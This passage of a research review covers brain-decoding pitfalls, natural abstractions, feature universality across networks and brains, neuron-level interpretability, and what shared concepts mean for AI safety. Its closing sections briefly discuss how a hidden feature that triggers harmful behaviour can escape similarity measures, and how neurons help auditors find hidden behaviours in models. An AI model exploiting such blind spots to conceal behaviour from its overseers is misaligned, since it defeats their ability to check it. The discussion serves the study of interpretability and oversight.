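If the brain data contain no information about the words, P(brain | words) is the same for every candidate, and the prior alone determines the decoder's choice. The decoder still produces fluent sentences, but they are unrelated to what the person heard. Fluency is therefore not evidence of successful decoding, and researchers have to compare the decoder's accuracy with that of text generated without the relevant brain data.

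### Reconstructing images

Recent methods for reconstructing images generally use a regression to convert brain activity into the features of a pretrained network, then a generator to turn those features into a picture. Many combine CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, with a diffusion model, which produces realistic pictures from noise, guided by a text or its embedding. The results can closely resemble the photographs a person saw.

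*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two such methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser. Both had produced impressive pictures from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI responses to photographs. But the training and test photographs in that dataset cover similar subjects, so a decoder could identify the type of scene and the generator could then make up a typical example.

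The researchers therefore applied both methods to a dataset whose test images came from different categories than the training images. They collected five captions for each training image, which the methods need for training. The reconstructed pictures still looked realistic but matched the originals much less closely. When people had viewed simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures that looked nothing like the shapes. An older method without a text-guided generator gave faithful results on both datasets, so the recordings contained usable information about the images.

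Part of the problem lies in the regression. Ridge regression predicts the features of a new image as a weighted sum of the features of the training images:

predicted features = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₙyₙ

where yᵢ holds the features of training image i, and the weights aᵢ depend on the new brain activity. If the training images form a few clusters, such as beaches, trains and kitchens, the prediction is restricted to mixtures of those clusters. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, a regression trained on more varied clusters could predict features outside its training set, so the problem is not inherent in decoding.

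### Controls for a strong prior

In one control, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's responses across the test images, which removed any information about the images from the brain data. They then ran StableDiffusionReconstruction on the shuffled data. As in the original study, they generated five pictures for each test image and kept the one most similar to the image the person had seen. Some of the chosen pictures were still convincing.

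The selection step uses the correct answer, which a decoder is supposed to recover from the brain. If a random picture has a 20% chance of looking like a plausible match, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Brain-Diffuser did not select its pictures this way.

*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct what people imagine, explains why common scores can overrate a reconstruction. A typical picture of the right category can share features with the original, and people may rate it highly because it looks realistic. The review recommends a null-signal control, which measures how well the whole method does when the brain data carry no information. It also cites a reanalysis that raised concerns about selective reporting of runs and circular evaluation in one published result on mental imagery.

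*Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that realism is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine, because spurious reconstructions look equally realistic. A better test is whether the reconstruction can be used to pick out the original from 100 candidates. A genuine reconstruction might pass 90% of the time, and a spurious one only 1% of the time if the test is hard enough. Passing would then have a likelihood ratio of 90, which would raise a 20% prior probability that the reconstruction is genuine to 96%.

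The strength of the evidence depends on the choice of candidates, however. Suppose the 100 candidates are ten pictures from each of ten categories. A decoder that recovers only the category would be right 10% of the time, so the ratio would fall to 9 and the probability to 69%. If every candidate came from a different category, recovering the category would be enough to pass. The test should therefore include many pictures of the same kind of scene.

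### Shared information without shared computation

These controls can show that a reconstruction contains information from the brain. If the decoder has no other access to the original image, information theory sets a limit:

I(image; reconstruction) ≤ I(image; brain activity)

Here, I is mutual information, or how much one variable reveals about another. A generator can make a reconstruction more accurate by adding what is usually true, such as a blue sky above a beach. But it can't reliably show that this particular sky was grey unless the brain activity carries that information.

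Successful decoding requires brain activity and the network's features to share information about the stimulus, but the brain need not compute those features the way the network does, or at all. For example, a decoder can learn to predict the embedding of a photograph's caption from the brain activity of someone looking at the photograph. This is possible because the activity and the embedding both depend on what the photograph shows, even though the visual system starts from light and the text model from words.

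Some decoding methods do not use a deep network. According to Shirakawa and colleagues, Miyawaki and colleagues trained separate decoders to estimate the contrast in small parts of the visual field, then combined their outputs. After training on 400 random patterns in a 10-by-10 grid of black and white squares, the method could reconstruct shapes and letters that were not in the training set.

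## What convergence would imply for interpretability and shared concepts

Some AI safety researchers hope that convergence would make AI systems easier to understand. If people and models categorize the world in similar ways, researchers should be able to find human concepts inside a model. Features they identify in one model should also appear in other models and in brains, and brain recordings might help them interpret or steer a model.

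### Natural abstractions

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes that most physical systems have a short summary containing everything about them that is relevant to distant parts of the world. The temperature of a gas is such a summary, because it predicts the gas's effects elsewhere without the position of every molecule. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many kinds of minds learn roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people use. If so, it would be much easier to find which parts of an AI system's internal model of the world correspond to human concepts, a problem called ontology identification.

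Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one mind's concept must be translatable into another's. Two imaginary agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about observations X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different hidden quantities, or latents. Each agent's latent must account for everything the observations have in common, so that anyone who knows the latent learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. Under these assumptions, Bob's latent is certain to determine Alice's latent Λ if, and only if, either observation alone reveals Λ:

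Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium, and Alice's latent Λ is the temperature. Either region is enough to determine the temperature, and once Alice knows it, she can learn nothing more about one region from the other. Bob's latent has to contain whatever the regions share, so it must also determine the temperature. Bob could use the full state of either region as his latent, so Alice's latent can always be translated from his only if each region alone is enough to determine it.

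The theorem allows for small errors, but it does not show that human concepts meet its conditions, and some sets of observations have no natural latent. A system much more capable than people would also presumably make different predictions from theirs. Even if Bob's latent determines Alice's, the translation may be too complicated for anyone to find.

In the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, one reader distinguished the claim that some abstractions are useful from the stronger claim that they are unique. Only uniqueness would guarantee that people and AI systems use the same abstractions. Another reader pointed out that Western anthropologists had great difficulty understanding traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by imagining how a reference island moves against the stars. A third expected "tree" to be a more natural concept than "justice",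 which depends on human social instincts.

Wentworth replied that different minds don't have to share all their abstractions. For example, people on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow. But in Wentworth's view, natural abstractions are distinct from one another, so two minds that both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different versions of it. Wentworth thinks this explains how people can learn a word from a few examples. But people's ability to do this is weak evidence about AI systems, since people also share a biology and often a culture.

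### Dimensions shared by networks and brains

Chen and Bonner's study of universal dimensions provides some of the best evidence that vision networks learn common features. Chen and Bonner used the following method:

1. They recorded each layer's responses to about 72,000 photographs, discarded information about position, and used principal component analysis to divide the responses into separate dimensions.
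2. They predicted each dimension's values for 872 other photographs from the activity of every other network in the comparison. The median correlation is the dimension's universality.
3. They also predicted the dimension from the fMRI responses of eight people to the same photographs. The average correlation is its brain similarity.

Most of the more than 200,000 dimensions had near-zero universality and little brain similarity. A small group scored high on both. Among networks trained on different tasks, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.68, which fell to 0.32 after the researchers controlled for each dimension's rank by variance.

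The shared dimensions include more than edges and brightness. In a late layer, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs by content, such as food, animals or sports. Their similarity to a text model's embeddings of the photographs' captions was 0.37, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions.

Agreement between networks does not guarantee agreement with the brain. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but those dimensions had much lower brain similarity. Chen and Bonner add that networks trained to count red pixels would all share a useless feature.

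A few shared dimensions are enough to preserve a network's RSA score, even though the private ones far outnumber them. If a layer has five shared dimensions with a variance of 100 each and 1,000 private ones with a variance of 0.1 each, the shared dimensions are only 0.5% of the total but account for 83% of the variance (500/600). They therefore dominate the RSA score, which is why, as Mineault argues, a shared core can coexist with poor reverse predictivity.

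Human vision also uses far more than ten dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found that people share thousands of dimensions of brain activity, and that methods limited to the largest ones miss most of the information about an image. RSA therefore detects the small core most easily, but that core may leave out much of what people see.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) extended the search for shared dimensions to 162 vision models, with 50 dimensions from each. The models shared a set of dimensions that people could interpret, and these predicted both activity in macaque IT and human similarity judgments. Features that recur in many vision models are therefore a reasonable place to look for human concepts.

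### Matching single units

Chen and Bonner's dimensions are mixtures of many units. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether single units also correspond. It found that the privileged axes, the directions that belong to single neurons or units, were consistent across people, across networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input.

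This supports the strong alignment that Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts, although consistency across systems does not mean that every unit has a counterpart. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) investigated why the axes recur. They trained 180 small image networks either to match the axes of a reference network or to avoid them. The matching networks classified images more accurately, especially when the objective applied to deeper layers. Part of the difference may have arisen because avoiding the axes forced networks away from a good solution, rather than because matching them helped.

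Nonlinear activation functions could favour particular axes, but Robinson (2025) found that whether specialised, brain-like units emerge depends on how a network is trained and not strictly on its architecture. *Invariant inter subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex* compared recordings from 19 patients and found that the pattern of distances between responses was the most consistent aspect of the code. Each electrode sums the activity of many neurons, so matches could still exist at a finer scale. But for comparing people with models, relations between concepts may be a safer guide than individual units.

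### Readable neurons in language models

Many neurons in language models respond to unrelated things, so interpretability researchers had largely stopped studying neurons one at a time. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network mixes concepts because it has more concepts than neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

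In 2026, several teams found that this step may often be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) showed that a model's own neurons form as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that roughly 90% of these "poles" in one open model have one main job. The figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the researcher includes.

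In another model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert neurons, which are active only for some tokens. The model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. Using written descriptions of individual neurons, a second model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

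*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds the name "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

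A person who could understand any single neuron in a model might still be unable to follow how the neurons together produce an answer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

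These findings fit Khosla and colleagues' evidence that single units matter, but they address the different question of whether a model's neurons are readable, meaning that someone can describe what they do. A neuron can be readable even if the brain has no matching neuron, so interpretability could succeed without convergence between models and brains.

### Human judgments of similarity

Researchers can also compare concepts through behaviour. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million judgments in which language models and models that also process images chose the odd one out of three objects. They summarised the similarities among 1,854 objects with 66 dimensions, which people could interpret and which corresponded to activity in brain areas for faces, bodies and places.

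The models had learned from huge amounts of human writing, so they may partly reproduce how people describe similarity. Their choices also don't show that they use the same dimensions in other tasks. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner et al., 2024) found that an image network's dimensions looked interpretable but differed substantially from people's when the two were compared directly. The network relied more on visual properties and less on meaning than people did.

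Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, reduced such differences through training. They trained a "teacher" model to imitate human similarity judgments, then used it to adjust pretrained vision models. The adjusted models matched human judgments better and coped better with unfamiliar kinds of images. Human-like structure can therefore be useful to a model even when it does not emerge without such training. But a match produced this way is not evidence of natural convergence, just as a high score after brain-tuning is not.

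### Steering along brain-derived axes

Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, tried to use brain activity as a set of coordinates for language models. From MEG recordings of 12 people listening to 60 stories, Andric estimated a pattern of brain activity for each word and extracted 20 axes from these patterns. A linear regression then learned to predict a word's position on each axis from a language model's activity h. To steer the model along axis k, Andric added the regression's weights W_k for that axis to the activity:

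h ← h + α W_k / ‖W_k‖

where α sets the direction and strength of the change. The clearest result came from an axis linked to word frequency in a small model called TinyLlama. Steering along it shifted the frequency of the words the model produced by 0.92 standard deviations, while a random direction had almost no effect. A direction derived from text alone, by comparing the model's activity for common and rare words, produced a larger shift of 1.67. The brain-derived axis did make the output slightly more fluent, which the text-derived direction did not.

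Andric's method makes it hard to credit the brain recordings for the axes. A regression predicted the word patterns from word frequency, part of speech and the change in a GPT model's embedding. The recordings determined how the regression combined these features but could add little else about a word. Leaving out GPT's embeddings hardly changed the main axes, but leaving out word frequency reduced the frequency axis's correlation to 0.19. Andric therefore calls that axis supervised rather than emergent.

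An axis that separates living from non-living things is closer to a human concept, but steering along it changed how often the output mentioned living things by only 0.17 standard deviations. The study shows that researchers can steer small models through a brain-derived map, though it gives little reason to prefer such a map to directions learned from text.

Moral concepts might be a more valuable target. In one study that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed, training language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral judgments did not consistently improve either the models' brain similarity or their performance on moral reasoning.

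### Shared concepts and safety

People and AI systems could share all their concepts and still have different goals. Two chess players share the concept of checkmate, but each wants to checkmate the other. Wentworth's hypothesis is about the things people care about, which are the inputs to human values, and it does not imply that an AI system will care about them too. Finding a model's concept of honesty could still help researchers check whether the model is being honest, or train it to be.

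Most evidence for shared concepts also comes from ordinary photographs and text. Feather and colleagues' metamers show that a network can treat an image as a familiar object when people see only noise. A system with abilities beyond the human range may also use concepts that no human has. One commenter on Wentworth's proposal compared our position to that of ancient cultures without the number zero. Recordings of human brains would help little in identifying such concepts.

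The dimensions that people and models don't share may matter most for safety, and similarity scores can easily miss them. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that learned two tasks perfectly. The easy task was to report the value of one input, and the hard one was to decide whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the network's last hidden layer, and the hard one for only about 5%. Under RSA, the network looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task. If the hard feature triggered harmful behaviour, someone relying on the score would have almost no warning.

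Lampinen and colleagues also discuss an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compute on encrypted data. The system's activity then has no visible relation to what it computes. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a system this opaque, but the example shows that a system can contain a concept in a form that similarity measures cannot detect.

The commenter who doubted that abstractions are unique still thought researchers could succeed if a model learned many useful abstractions and they could pick out the ones that match human concepts. Models trained on human text and captions are also likely to learn human concepts, because they need them to predict what people write. This argument is weaker for skills that a model learns without human examples.

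A feature can also be readable without being shared. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models. Such tools are becoming more important because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey gives this as one reason for Anthropic's shift towards near-term safety work.

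These tools don't require a match with the brain, but their descriptions must remain accurate when a model behaves in a new way. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that a main purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. A neuron's description may be accurate for ordinary text but miss what the neuron does in the rare situation where the model causes harm.
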